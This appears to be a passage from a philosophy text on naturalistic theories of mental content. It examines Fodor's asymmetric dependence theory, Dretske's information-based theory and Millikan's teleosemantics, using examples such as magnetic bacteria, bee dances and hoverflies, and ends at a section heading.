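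Boghossian thinks Fodor's reply also harms the theory as a whole. If background beliefs can connect almost any smell or glimpse to COW, they can also connect almost any object to COW. A man may think that a horse is a cow because the Pope said so and he believes whatever the Pope says. To describe a situation in which only cows cause COW, we would have to exclude every belief that could mislead someone in this way. There is no limit to the number of such beliefs, and Boghossian doesn't see how anyone could be sure of having excluded them all without already having a theory of their contents.

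### Where does the dependence come from?

DOG is physically a pattern of activity in some neurons. It would be strange if foxes could produce that pattern only because dogs can, so we would expect an explanation. The obvious explanation is that the woman mistakes foxes for dogs and DOG is her symbol for dogs, but this assumes the meaning that the dependence is supposed to explain. Several critics have made this objection, and it seems to me the most damaging one.

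Fodor has a better answer for look-alikes. Dogs and foxes at dusk both act on the same visual mechanism, so damage to it would stop both from triggering the concept. This explanation doesn't mention meaning, but it doesn't cover every case. Uslu reports an objection by Aytekin and Sayan that a horse may trigger COW because it shares features with cows, but milk triggers COW without sharing any. Milk triggers COW through what the person knows about where milk comes from. It is hard to explain why that route depends on the link between cows and COW without mentioning the contents of her beliefs.

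Boghossian raises a similar objection using an imaginary liquid, XYZ, that is chemically different from water but that nobody can tell apart from it. Fodor explains why WATER means H₂O and not XYZ by saying that situations in which only H₂O triggers the symbol are closer to reality than those in which only XYZ does. Both would require making the two liquids distinguishable, but the XYZ situations are further away because they would also require changing people's disposition to apply WATER only to liquid of the same kind as their local samples.

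Boghossian replies that the first step may not require equally large changes in both directions. Suppose that a tiny alteration to the tissue in our noses would give XYZ an unmistakable smell, while making H₂O unmistakable would require large changes to us and our surroundings. If we count only physical changes, the XYZ situation may then be closer, in which case WATER would mean XYZ. Fodor could avoid this by giving extra weight to the change in people's disposition. But he concedes that this disposition is an intention to use "water" for a natural kind, so giving it extra weight because it is an intention would assume what the theory is meant to explain. Fodor says that he can count the change without mentioning that it is an intention, but that helps only if the other changes cancel out, and in Boghossian's case they don't.

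Fodor could treat the asymmetric dependence as a basic fact about laws without making his theory circular. But the content of every thought would then rest on unexplained relations between laws about neurons, and a naturalist would have little reason to think she understands content any better than before.

### Electrodes and tumours

Unlike the appeal to normal conditions, asymmetric dependence handles symbols caused by questions, but it has trouble with electrodes, which normal conditions easily excluded. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argued in the early 1990s that electrodes fired in the right sequence could produce the pattern of activity that constitutes COW in someone's brain. A blow to the head, a drug or a tumour might do the same, and none of these seems to depend on cows for its effect. The third condition requires that every other cause of the symbol depend on cows, so a single independent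 cause violates it.

Since electrodes could probably induce almost any brain event, very few symbols would meet Fodor's conditions. The theory could still be true, because the conditions are only meant to be sufficient, but it would be irrelevant to actual human thoughts. Uslu thinks Fodor may be able to overcome the problem, but also says there is no concrete evidence that the power of electrodes depends on cows. A defender might instead restrict the condition to psychological causes, but she would then have to say which causes are psychological without appealing to states with content.

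Robert Rupert's theory (1999) avoids most of the difficulty by counting only what has happened to the person. Suppose a symbol was triggered in four of her six encounters with one kind of animal, all three with a second kind, and one of four with a third. The symbol is about the second kind because that kind triggers it most efficiently, even though the first has triggered it more often. Causes that are merely possible, such as electrodes that could be implanted, don't count. The theory has trouble with questions, however. A child who has often heard "What animal goes oink, oink?" and has seldom recognised a real pig might turn out to have a symbol that means the question. The theory also applies only to natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances, so it doesn't cover failed requests or satisfied customers.

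### Properties that never come apart

Fodor's test requires that one causal link would survive if another broke, but sometimes neither would survive without the other. People once used "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that they couldn't tell apart. If jadeite had stopped triggering JADE then, nephrite would have stopped too, and vice versa. Because each link depends on the other, JADE can't mean either mineral under Fodor's test.

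The second condition, that Xs have actually caused the symbol, removes some of these rivals. A substance found only on Pluto has never caused anyone to think WATER, so WATER can't be about it, however closely it resembles water. But suppose, Boghossian says, that traces of the substance are in our lakes, and that it differs from H₂O only in having gravity strong enough to kill any observer. It has then caused some occurrences of WATER, and nobody could distinguish it from H₂O, so on Fodor's theory it belongs to the content of WATER, though most people would call it an impurity. The condition also implies that UNICORN must be a compound of other symbols, perhaps HORSE and HORN, because no unicorn has ever caused a thought. Boghossian sees no reason why every symbol for something that doesn't exist should be a compound.

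Quine's rabbit is the extreme case. It is impossible to have a rabbit without an undetached rabbit part, such as an ear still on the rabbit, or to have the part without the rabbit. No improvement in eyesight or chemistry could therefore let someone detect one without the other. For every law linking rabbits to RABBIT, there is a law linking undetached rabbit parts to RABBIT, and neither law could hold without the other.

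Fodor took up this problem in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994). According to Brook's *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (1997), the book's central question is whether thinking can still be computation if content is a relation between the brain and the world. Fodor answers the rabbit problem by arguing that computation can help settle content. Two thinkers whose symbols have the same causes may be disposed to draw different inferences, and these differences can reveal which of the two things each is thinking about.

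Counting provides a simple illustration, though it is not Fodor's own. A man looks at one rabbit and concludes that there is exactly one thing in the field to which his symbol applies. His inference favours "rabbit" as the symbol's meaning, because if it meant "undetached rabbit part", he should have counted the ears, feet and tail and reached a larger number.

Critics of the reply deny that inferences can discriminate finely enough. In the counting example, the conclusion that there is exactly one relies on a symbol for sameness, and that symbol needs a content too. Suppose it means "belongs to the same rabbit as". The ear and the foot then count as the same, so a man whose symbol means "undetached rabbit part" will also conclude that there is exactly one. Further inferences might reveal the difference. If he thinks the ear is white and the foot is brown, he shouldn't think they are the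 same thing. But one can reinterpret WHITE and BROWN as well, much as the twisted reference scheme reinterpreted "is full". To stop this, Fodor has to say that inferences alone fix the contents of some symbols, at least the logical ones.

That position is uncomfortable for Fodor because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* explains, he argued for years that having a concept requires almost no particular beliefs or inferences. Berkeley thought that chairs were mental, and Fodor saw no reason to deny him the concept of a chair or the concept of the mental. Fodor could reply that he needs inferences only for symbols such as AND and SAME, which causal theorists never claimed to explain. But then the causal relation that was supposed to fix the content of RABBIT does so only with the help of those inferences.

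Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, adds a second problem. Several properties may have lawful links to one symbol, but several symbols may also have lawful links to one property. For example, dogs cause ANIMAL as well as DOG. Mariano argues that Fodor was largely unaware of the second problem and solved neither.

### The symbols in an intention

The theory so far concerns single symbols, but the content of an intention is a whole state of affairs. Fodor holds that a belief or a desire is a relation to a sentence in the language of thought. The Internet Encyclopedia says the content of such a sentence depends on the contents of its symbols and how they are put together. Believing that there is milk at the shop and intending to buy milk are different relations to different sentences, but both sentences contain MILK. The relation makes one state a belief and the other an intention, and the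 symbols determine what each is about.

This removes a difficulty that intentions seem to raise for any causal theory, which is that what a person intends hasn't happened yet and so can't have caused her intention. On Fodor's account, the intended event doesn't need to cause the intention, because MILK has its content in virtue of a law linking it to milk and keeps that content when it occurs in a plan for tomorrow. Asymmetric dependence suits this case better than an appeal to normal conditions does, since people normally think about buying milk when there is none in front of them.

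The four candidates for the manager's intention then correspond to different mental sentences. One contains symbols for the page and the number zero, and another contains symbols for customers and serving. If she stands in the intending relation to the second, she intends that customers be served, even if a manager with the first sentence in her head would have sent the same message. An interpretationist could not choose between the two contents on the basis of those messages, but Fodor would say that the sentence in her head determines which one she intends.

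Her intention may not be the one we expect. Perhaps the sentence she had in mind when she formed it was the one she typed, about the count on the status page. Then a doctored page would satisfy that intention. Her anger on discovering the doctoring would show that she also wanted the shop to work, and perhaps that she had a second intention to that effect. But if no sentence about failures or customers played any part in her planning, Fodor's account gives us no ground for saying that she intended anything about them, though most people think she did.

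Suppose instead that her sentence contains ERROR. Numbers on the page trigger that symbol, and so do lines in the log and complaints about failed requests. When the log broke last month, complaints still made her think of errors. Plausibly, the numbers trigger ERROR only because she takes them as a sign of failed requests, and failed requests would still trigger it if she stopped trusting the page. If so, ERROR is about failed requests, not the numbers. This explanation relies on her beliefs about the page, so a strict naturalist would want it restated without them.

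The theory does less to separate failed requests from customers who go without service. Unlike rabbits and their parts, one can occur without the other, but she has never had to think about them separately. Suppose she heard about the blank pages marked as successes. If she would call them errors whatever words the engineer used, ERROR covers more than requests that the servers record as failed. If her reaction would depend on the engineer's words, there may be no fact about which link depends on which, and the interpretationist's problem of tied interpretations would recur for the symbol's content. In 1984 Fodor noted that a symbol might meet a naturalistic condition for representation in more than one way, but he set the question aside.

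The manager also might not know which content her symbol had. Brook observes that we often don't know what a word means, but that it is hard to think of ourselves as not knowing the contents of our own thoughts. If those contents depend on laws linking her brain to servers and customers, she could fail to know them. She could say with complete confidence that she wants the errors gone, yet be unable to say whether a blank page is an error.

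## Dretske's theory of learned indicators

While Fodor compared the things that would trigger a symbol now, Fred Dretske asked how a state in someone's head came to do its job. His answer relies mainly on what the person has learned. He began with information, which he took to exist whether or not anyone uses it. A fuel gauge carries information about the tank, and tracks in the snow carry information about the animal that made them. Dretske's (1983) *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a summary of his 1981 book, calls information "the raw material out of which minds were manufactured."

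### Information and probability

Engineers already had a mathematical theory of communication, but it measures the amount of information and doesn't specify what the information is about. A fair die generates about 2.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 6) whichever face comes up, so the measure doesn't distinguish a three from a five. Dretske wanted to define what information a particular signal carries. On his definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F when the probability that s is F is 1 given r and k, but less than 1 given k alone, where k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source.

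Here k stands for what the receiver already knows. Suppose a chess player could have moved her knight to either of two squares. The news that it isn't on one of them carries the information that it is on the other, but only for someone who knows that she had no third option. Knowledge already has content, so Dretske left k out when he explained the simplest representations.

Dretske had reasons for requiring a probability of exactly 1, though this sounds too demanding. Suppose the threshold were 0.9, and a signal made it 0.91 probable that the log was full and 0.91 probable that the server was down. The signal would carry each piece of information but might not carry both together, because the probability that both are true could be as low as 0.82. Information could also disappear as it passed from one signal to another. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may make A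 only about 0.83 probable. Dretske thought that an accurate copy of an accurate copy must still carry the original information, and he called this the xerox principle.

Because the probability must be 1, information can't be false. If a gauge reading carries the information that there is petrol in the tank, then there is petrol in the tank. Dretske says that false information is no more information than a decoy duck is a duck. A signal therefore carries information much as Colleen's spots mean measles.

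Dretske holds that we work out these probabilities against a stable background, which he calls the channel conditions. This is his answer to sceptics who might object that nothing ever makes anything certain, since the spring in a gauge could always break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of a doorbell, whose ringing indicates that someone is at the door. The ringing would no longer indicate this if people started making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels began to ring them.

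A signal usually carries many pieces of information. A signal that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle. If the shop's log and status page are working properly, a "3" on the page carries the information that the log has three new lines and, by the xerox principle, that three requests failed. So information alone doesn't select one content, and it can't be false. Dretske therefore needed something more to explain belief.

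### The learning period

In Dretske's 1981 theory, a concept gets its meaning through learning. He compares a concept to a symbol on a map. Blue ink means water because mapmakers use it to carry the information that there is water at that place. If a careless mapmaker prints it over dry land, it still means water, and the map is wrong.

Dretske thinks teaching gives a brain state a meaning without anyone assigning it one. Adults show a child birds and things that aren't birds, and correct her mistakes, until a structure in her brain responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. That structure then means "bird". If she later sees an airplane and says "bird", the same structure has responded to something that isn't a bird, so she has a false belief.

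Every sample of water contains oxygen atoms, so a child who learns the concept of water from such samples also receives the information that oxygen is present. Dretske has to explain why her concept doesn't mean "contains oxygen". He suggests showing her rust, or air, which also contain oxygen. She won't call them water, so she hasn't learned to respond to the presence of oxygen.

Fodor's 1984 objection to the learning period is that if an airplane had flown over on the last day of the child's lessons, she would have called it a bird. So she had learned to respond to birds or airplanes, and when she says "bird" at an airplane a week later, she is right. Dretske can't easily dismiss this case as hypothetical, because his own answer about oxygen relies on what the child would do with samples her teachers never showed her.

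Dretske might say that the teacher would have corrected the child if she had called an airplane a bird. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the word's content would then depend on the teacher's intention that she learn "bird" and not "bird or airplane", and the theory was supposed to explain such contents without presupposing any. He might say instead that the absence of airplanes was one of the channel conditions at her school, but he would need a reason for holding that condition fixed that didn't depend on already knowing what "bird" means. Fodor also saw no principled way to say when learning stops, since children go on mixing correct and incorrect uses of a word for a long time.

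### Magnetic bacteria

In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, where indicating means carrying information in the strict sense, regardless of what the receiver already knows (k). Because a state can fail to perform its function, it can represent something that isn't there. As a simple natural case, Dretske considered bacteria that live in the sea and need to avoid oxygen.

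Some bacteria contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that line up with the magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the field slopes down into the earth toward magnetic north, so a bacterium that follows its magnets swims down to the mud, where there is little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium may follow it up to the surface and die. The magnetosomes then seem to have misrepresented where the oxygen-free water is.

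When a bar magnet leads a bacterium into oxygen-rich water, whether its magnetosomes have misrepresented anything depends on what they have the function of indicating. If their function is to indicate the direction of oxygen-free water or of the earth's magnetic north, they have, because the magnet has overridden the earth's field. If their function is only to indicate the direction of the local field, they have worked perfectly and the bacterium has been unlucky. Natural selection doesn't settle which description is right, because the bacterium's ancestors survived by following the local field to oxygen-free water.

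According to Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Dretske concluded that in simple organisms there is "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation at this level". Bergman lists him among writers who have suggested that simple representations may really be indeterminate. If Dretske is right, a state's function makes error possible only once we know what that function is, and we can't learn that from the history of such a simple organism.

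### The argument from changing cues

A second detector would help a little. Suppose the bacterium could also sense light, and either darkness or the magnetic field was enough to produce the same inner state. The state could no longer be about the magnetic field in particular, and oxygen-free water would be a natural candidate for its content. But the state might also mean "magnetic north or reduced light", since either one reliably produces it. This is the disjunction problem again, with nearby cues in place of dogs and foxes.

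Dretske's solution was to consider animals that can learn new cues. Garson's example is a kangaroo rat that can recognise a rattlesnake by sight or sound, either of which produces the same brain state. The rat then learns to recognise the snake's smell, so the smell produces that state too. At any moment the list of cues that would produce the state is finite, but it can keep growing. If the state's content stays the same throughout the rat's life, that content can't be a list of cues, because the list changes. On this argument the state is about the rattlesnake, which stays the same as the rat learns new cues.

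The argument assumes that the content stays the same. The state might instead mean "this look or this sound" before the rat learns the smell, and "this look, this sound or this smell" afterwards. On that reading, a rubber snake that looked exactly like a real one would not deceive the rat, because one of those cues would be present. Saying that content must be constant because the snake is what matters to the rat would assume what the argument is supposed to prove.

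Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, denies that perception represents light waves or retinal images, but his explanation differs from Dretske's. Garson reports that Schulte passes over Dretske's appeal to learning and requires a state's content to be the least disjunctive of its normal causes. Garson objects that this rule seems to have been added only to get the right answer, whereas Dretske points to an ability that some animals have.

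Garson also replies to the suggestion that content changes with the cues. On Garson's view, the content of a state should mirror a function, and no mechanism common to the species has the function of responding to one particular list of cues. The mechanism's function is to respond to whatever cues learning recruits. So the list is never the content, even for one rat on one day, and Garson thinks Dretske was wrong to say that contents vary over time. This argument rules out the lists but doesn't establish the snake as the content, since "whatever cue learning has recruited" also describes the nearer end of the causal chain and never changes. To show that the content is the snake, Garson has to say that learning recruits these cues because they are signs of snakes. That seems plausible, but the argument then depends mainly on why learning recruits a cue, and much less on the growth of the list.

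Barry Loewer raised a different problem in 1987. An animal stops learning when it dies, so a finite list could cover every cue it ever used. Loewer considered letting Dretske count the cues that the animal could have learned, but wasn't sure this would work. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues more generally that Dretske can't get the possibility of misrepresentation he needs from either learning or a meaning that stays the same over time. The argument would also imply, oddly, that an animal's inborn senses couldn't misrepresent anything until it had learned something.

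### How past indication explains behaviour

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) Dretske no longer required learning for all content, only for content that explains what an animal does. As Stich summarises the account, an inner state C indicates some condition F but at first has no influence on a movement M. Through conditioning, C comes to cause M because it indicates F. Indicating F is now C's function, so C represents F, and since C also helps to control behaviour, it is a belief or something close to one.

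The explanation relies on a distinction between two kinds of cause. In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, Dretske (2004) calls an event a triggering cause if an effect regularly follows it. A structuring cause is what makes the triggering cause have that effect. In the paper's example, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor. The hardware and the programming are the structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor rather than, say, printing a page.

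Suppose a young jay lives in a wood where every orange-and-black butterfly is poisonous. Seeing one produces state C in the jay's brain, but at first C has no effect on whether the jay eats the butterfly. The jay eats one and is violently sick. After one or two such meals, C makes the jay turn away. When another butterfly lands nearby, seeing it triggers C, and C triggers the turn. A biologist could describe each step in terms of nerves and muscles, but to explain why C leads to turning away rather than pecking, she has to go back to the earlier meals, when C indicated something poisonous. On Dretske's view, this past fact about what C indicated is the structuring cause of the behaviour, and this is how content helps explain behaviour.

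Now suppose harmless butterflies with the same colouring move into the wood. They also produce C, and the jay turns away from good food. If C's function is to indicate poisonous food, the jay has made a mistake, and its earlier illness explains the mistake.

The case also shows why critics find Dretske's notion of indication too strict. For C to indicate poison while the jay was learning, the probability of poison given C had to be 1. If one butterfly in ten had been harmless, C would not have indicated poison, and conditioning could not have given it the function of indicating it. But a jay would probably learn to avoid butterflies that made it sick nine times out of ten. Fodor doubted that real learning would often meet the strict condition, given that the same state can misrepresent afterwards. Dretske sometimes wrote of a "maximally indicated state", as if indication came in degrees,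 but he never developed the idea, and his arguments for a probability of 1 count against it.

In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) concludes that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though he thinks the way it fails points to a better theory. Millikan doubts that an animal's visual system can have the function of maintaining a correlation. The correlation between seeing red and the presence of something red holds across everyone's visual systems, and it is not the function of hers to make other people's work. A visual system may well produce states that carry information when it works properly, but she considers this a side effect, like the thumping of the heart.

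It is also doubtful whether the fact that C indicates poison explains the jay's learned avoidance. One butterfly and one illness might be enough to make the jay avoid orange and black, even if most such butterflies were harmless. That meal would then have changed its brain, and the general fact that C indicated poison would have played no part. Dretske's account is more convincing when learning takes many trials, because an unreliable cue would not be followed by illness often enough to strengthen the link.

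Over many trials, the manager has learned to notice signs of trouble with the shop. At first she relied only on angry phone calls. Later she learned to read the status page, and then to worry when orders suddenly dropped. Each new cue caught her attention because it went with such trouble. On Dretske's account, this history supports saying that her thought of an error is about that trouble and not about a number on the page. It doesn't determine whether the thought is about failed requests or customers who go without service. Showing her a case where only one of them occurs, as Dretske would show the child rust, helps only if she has a settled reaction to it. The history also bears only on what she believes is happening. Dretske explains desires separately, by what reinforces behaviour.

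## Millikan's theory of biological purpose and use

Ruth Millikan argued in her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* that a state's content depends on how organisms have used states of that kind and on what conditions had to hold for that use to succeed. On this view, a state can represent something that is usually absent when the state occurs. Unlike Dretske's theory, Millikan's does not require a learning period in which the state never occurs without the condition it comes to represent.

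### Proper functions

Millikan's theory rests on a historical definition of function, and she calls functions in her sense proper functions. The full definition takes up two chapters of the book, but Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a rough version. An item has the proper function of doing F if it meets either of these conditions:

1. It is a copy of earlier items, or a copy of copies, that did F partly because of the features it copied, and it exists because they did F.
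2. It is the product of something that itself has the function of doing F and that normally does F by making items of this sort.

Hearts, whose function is to pump blood, meet the first condition. The second condition covers things without ancestors, and Millikan calls the functions it gives them "derived". A can opener built on an entirely new principle is not a copy of anything, but its function is still to open cans. It gets that function from its inventor's intention, which on Millikan's view has a proper function of its own.

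Millikan explains an item's function by its history because defective items still have functions. A stopped heart, for example, still has the function of pumping blood. Resemblance to working items wouldn't explain this, because a piece of driftwood may look just like an oar without being one.

Several philosophers objected to definitions of this kind because William Harvey discovered the heart's function without knowing anything about natural selection. Millikan replies that she is proposing a theory of what functions are, not describing what people have in mind when they use the word "function", so Harvey could recognise a function without knowing what made it one. She also accepts that an exact copy of a person, formed by chance a moment ago, would have no functions.

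### Normal conditions

A device can perform its function only under certain conditions. A desk lamp gives no light under water, and a mouse without oxygen won't run from a cat. Stampe had appealed to normal conditions to fix what a state represents, but he needed a principled way to say which conditions are normal.

Millikan argues that normal conditions can't be average conditions. The average place in the universe is nearly empty and close to absolute zero. If we counted only the places where mice live, throwing every mouse except one, Amos, into outer space would make outer space the normal environment for Amos too. Normal conditions can't be the best conditions either, since a mouse does best in a world without cats.

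Millikan herself defines Normal conditions (she uses a capital N) historically, as those we have to mention when we explain how earlier items of the kind performed their function. These conditions may be rare. A sperm's tail has the function of getting it to an ovum, which it can do only if there is one within reach. Very few sperm are ever in that position, but the presence of an ovum is a Normal condition, since sperm have tails today only because of the few that were.

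### Producer and consumer

To find what a sign represents, Millikan considers the mechanism or animal that makes the sign (the producer) and the one that acts on it (the consumer). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her example of a beaver (the producer) that splashes the water with its tail, causing nearby beavers (the consumers) to dive for cover. Beavers presumably still respond this way because diving saved their ancestors when there was danger nearby, though it did them no good when there wasn't. The content of the splash is the condition that had to hold for diving to help in this way, so the splash means that there is danger.

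*Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the same distinction to monkeys' alarm calls and holds that the consumers' behaviour determines a call's truth condition. Suppose a call makes monkeys run up the nearest tree. If that has saved them from leopards but would not save them from eagles, the call means that there is a leopard, whatever prompted the monkey that gave it. A producer and a consumer can also be parts of one animal, as when a frog's visual system makes a representation and the system that controls its tongue uses it.

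A splash can mean danger even if most splashes are false alarms. Suppose that a beaver loses one unit of feeding time each time it dives, and the equivalent of 100 units on average when it ignores a real predator. Let p be the probability that a predator is nearby when a beaver splashes. Beavers that always dive lose 1 unit per splash, and beavers that never dive lose 100p on average, so diving is better when p is greater than 0.01. If p is 0.02, natural selection favours diving although 98 splashes in 100 are false alarms, and the two true alarms explain why beavers dive. A theory on which a sign means whatever usually accompanies it would imply that a splash means there is no danger.

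For Millikan, a condition that a sign's consumer needs is part of the content only if it varies with the signs according to a rule. A beaver needs water to dive and oxygen to survive, but both are there whether or not another beaver splashes, so neither is part of the splash's content. Critics argue that this still leaves contents too specific.

### The honeybee's dance

Honeybees provide a clearer example of such a rule. A worker that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, and other workers watch and fly off to collect it. On Millikan's account, the rule matches the angle of the dance to the direction of the nectar. If the nectar is 10 degrees from the line between the hive and the sun, the dancer should angle her dance 10 degrees from the vertical. The table compares this rule with a rival mapping that pairs dances and directions equally well.

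| Angle of the dance from vertical | Direction of nectar on the bees' rule | Direction of nectar on a rival mapping |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | towards the sun | 90° to the right of the sun |
| 10° to the right | 10° to the right of the sun | 100° to the right of the sun |
| 37° to the right | 37° to the right of the sun | 127° to the right of the sun |

Both mappings assign one direction to each dance, and on both a difference of 10 degrees between two dances corresponds to a difference of 10 degrees between two directions, so structure alone can't favour either. The way the watching bees use the dance favours the first. They fly in the direction that mapping gives, and their ancestors found nectar by doing so because the nectar was there. If a bee dances at 37 degrees and there is no nectar in the corresponding direction, her dance is false.

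Millikan sometimes describes representation as a matter of isomorphism, a mapping that preserves relations. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, doubts that this requirement adds anything of its own to the theory. The table supports his doubt, since mappings are easy to find and the consumers' past success is needed to select one of them.

The rule also gives content to dances that no bee has ever performed. Even if no bee has danced at exactly 37 degrees, such a dance would have a derived function, because the mechanism that produced it would have the function of sending workers to nectar by making dances that fit the rule. But this assumes that the bees' history settles which rule they follow, including for cases that have never come up.

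### Which rule a hoverfly follows

In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, Millikan (1990) defends that assumption against a sceptical problem that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. If a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, her answers fit addition, but they also fit a rule that gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. Any past behaviour fits endlessly many such rules, so nothing seems to make 125 the right answer when she first adds 68 and 57.

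She can't solve the problem by giving herself instructions, because those would need interpreting too. Her disposition to answer 125 doesn't solve it either. People are also disposed to make mistakes, so being disposed to give an answer doesn't make it correct. Millikan concludes that following a rule means having the purpose of following it. Some purposes must guide a person without being represented in her mind, since otherwise each would need a further purpose to determine how to interpret the representation. Millikan identifies these basic purposes with biological functions.

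Millikan's example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after passing females. Females are all about the same size, so he first sees them at about 0.7 metres, and they cruise at about 8 metres a second. He turns away from the female and accelerates in a straight line that will meet her path. Biologists found that the angle of his turn equals the angle of her image from the centre of his retina, minus a tenth of the image's speed in degrees per second, plus or minus 180 degrees. If the image is 60 degrees off centre and moving at 100 degrees a second, he turns 130 degrees the other way (60 − 10 − 180 = −130).

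Suppose that no female has ever passed a male with her image moving clockwise at between 500 and 510 degrees a second. Millikan invents the "quoverfly rule", which matches the hoverfly's rule except that the male does nothing in that range. Both rules fit every successful chase in history. She also compares them with the rule "if you see a female, catch it", which she calls distal because it concerns something at a distance from the fly, and with an "overkill rule" of darting after anything that makes an image of about half a degree.

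| Rule | Fits every past success? | Fits what males do now? | Explains their ancestors' success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn by the formula | yes | yes | yes |
| Turn by the formula, except between 500 and 510 degrees a second | yes | only if they have a blind spot for that range | no |
| Catch any female you see | yes | no, they often miss | yes |
| Dart after anything that makes a half-degree image | yes | yes | no |

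Only the rules with "yes" in the last column are biological purposes of the fly. The quoverfly rule is not one, because its exception plays no part in the explanation. Millikan compares it to a fur-lined red coat, which keeps her warm because it is fur-lined, not because it is fur-lined and red. Turning by the formula is still one of a male's purposes even if he is blind or injured and can't do it.

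The overkill rule is a harder case than Millikan allows. The biologists she quotes say that selection favoured a quick response over a careful check of the target, so males that darted at everything may have caught more females than choosier ones. Darting at everything would then help explain why the mechanism survived. She could reply that the chases after pebbles and birds were only a side effect of responding quickly, since none produced offspring.

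### How much the reply excludes

Millikan's argument works well against rules with a clause that has never applied. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the paper describe a "bent" rule on which the hoverfly should destroy itself if the image moves at some speed that has never occurred. As with the quoverfly rule, her answer is that the extra instruction contributed nothing to any fly's survival, so we can drop it from the explanation without loss.

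The argument assumes, though, that the bent rule is the ordinary rule with something added. We could invent a vocabulary in which the bent rule was short and the ordinary one needed an exception. Millikan admits that she relies on a distinction between natural properties and artificial ones such as grue, and says that defending it is a separate task. Lewis used the same distinction to choose directly between interpretations. Millikan uses it only to say which properties explain an event, and anyone who gives causal explanations seems to need it for that.

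Even if rules are limited to natural properties, choosing between them still depends heavily on simplicity. Suppose that every male is blind to images moving at 500 to 510 degrees a second, because no nervous system of this type could be built without the gap. Millikan says that the fly still has the purpose of turning by the formula in that range. But no ancestor ever turned in response to images in that range, and none could have. The rule "turn by the formula outside that range" also explains every successful chase, and it demands less of the fly. If we prefer the unrestricted rule, we do so because it is simpler, and someone could reasonably say that there is no fact about what the fly should do inside the gap.

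Millikan's argument doesn't pick out a single rule when two rules are linked as means and end and both contribute to the explanation. Turning by the formula and catching the female both explain why there are hoverflies, and she counts both as the fly's purposes, with the first as a means to the second. In the manager's case, her argument would rule out an intention that requests succeed only until the end of 2040, as Williams's appeal to reasons did. It wouldn't settle whether the intention is that no requests fail or that customers are served, if each helps to explain why acting on such intentions has worked.

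Arithmetic raises a further problem, because our distant ancestors did not survive by adding numbers such as 68 and 57. Millikan answers that a learned rule can be a biological purpose. Rats avoid any taste they encountered in the few hours before falling ill. A rat that falls ill after eating soap therefore acquires the purpose of avoiding anything that tastes like soap, even if no rat has eaten soap before and an infection caused the illness. In the same way, human learning mechanisms and lessons in arithmetic would together give a person the purpose of adding.

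This doesn't yet show that her purpose is to add rather than to follow Kripke's rule. Millikan leaves it to psychologists to work out how people learn arithmetic. When asked how she knows that we don't all mean Kripke's rule by "plus", she replies that if we did, "we all mean plus" would be the way to say so. But then the sentence is true whichever rule we mean, so it doesn't tell us which one that is. To settle this, one would have to show that the explanation of why our learning mechanisms helped our ancestors generally favours unrestricted rules over bent ones like Kripke's. That is plausible, since things rarely start to behave differently at an arbitrary number, but Millikan doesn't argue for it in detail.

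### What present causes contribute

*Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics* (Millikan 1991) groups Millikan with Dretske, because both base content on function, and compares her theory with the function-based one that Fodor gave up. Fodor's theory implied that a belief formed with everything working properly had to be true, whereas on Millikan's, a healthy male hoverfly chasing a distant bird has made a mistake although nothing inside him has gone wrong. His eyes and muscles have followed their pursuit formula perfectly, but the conditions that used to make it lead to females are missing.

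Fodor's later theory compares a symbol's present causes, so an electrode that triggers COW is a potential counterexample. For Millikan, the electrode would trigger COW when there was no cow, much as a pebble sets off a hoverfly, so she doesn't have to show that the electrode's effect depends on the effect of cows.

Millikan disagrees with Dretske about what must have happened in the past for a sign to have its content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she needs neither perfect indication during learning nor a separate account of the background conditions, because a sign only has to have matched its content often enough for its users to benefit. In 1989 she held that how a representation is produced is irrelevant to its content. Past causes matter only indirectly, since a producer whose signs never matched the world would not have been useful.

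It follows that two states can have the same content although different things trigger them. A male housefly also has the purpose of catching females, but he tracks them, so he responds to images by a different rule. Millikan makes the same point about language. There are many ways to tell whether a solution is acid, and Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, spoke English although she can't have relied on the same sensations as other speakers. Dretske had to consider an animal's ability to learn new cues before he could say that its state was about a snake and not the cues. Millikan can say this of an animal with a single inborn cue, provided that the snake explains why its response worked.

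Millikan therefore also treats foxes at dusk differently from Fodor. Although foxes trigger DOG, they are part of its content only if acting on DOG has succeeded when the animal was a fox. If a shepherd uses the symbol to call an animal that will herd sheep, this has only ever worked with dogs. If a lamb runs away from both animals, and its ancestors survived by doing so, its corresponding state may well mean "dog or fox", or something like "predator", and it is then no mistake for a fox to trigger it.

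## Which link in the causal chain a state represents

When a frog snaps at a fly, light from the fly forms a pattern on the frog's retina, a state arises in its brain, and its tongue shoots out. If all goes well, the frog swallows the fly and digests it. If the brain state represents something, it could represent the pattern of light, the small dark thing moving past, the fly, or the meal. The distal-content problem is to explain why it doesn't represent the pattern of light. Solving that problem still leaves the other three candidates, and teleosemantic theorists have disagreed for more than thirty years about which of them the state represents.

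### What frogs and toads respond to

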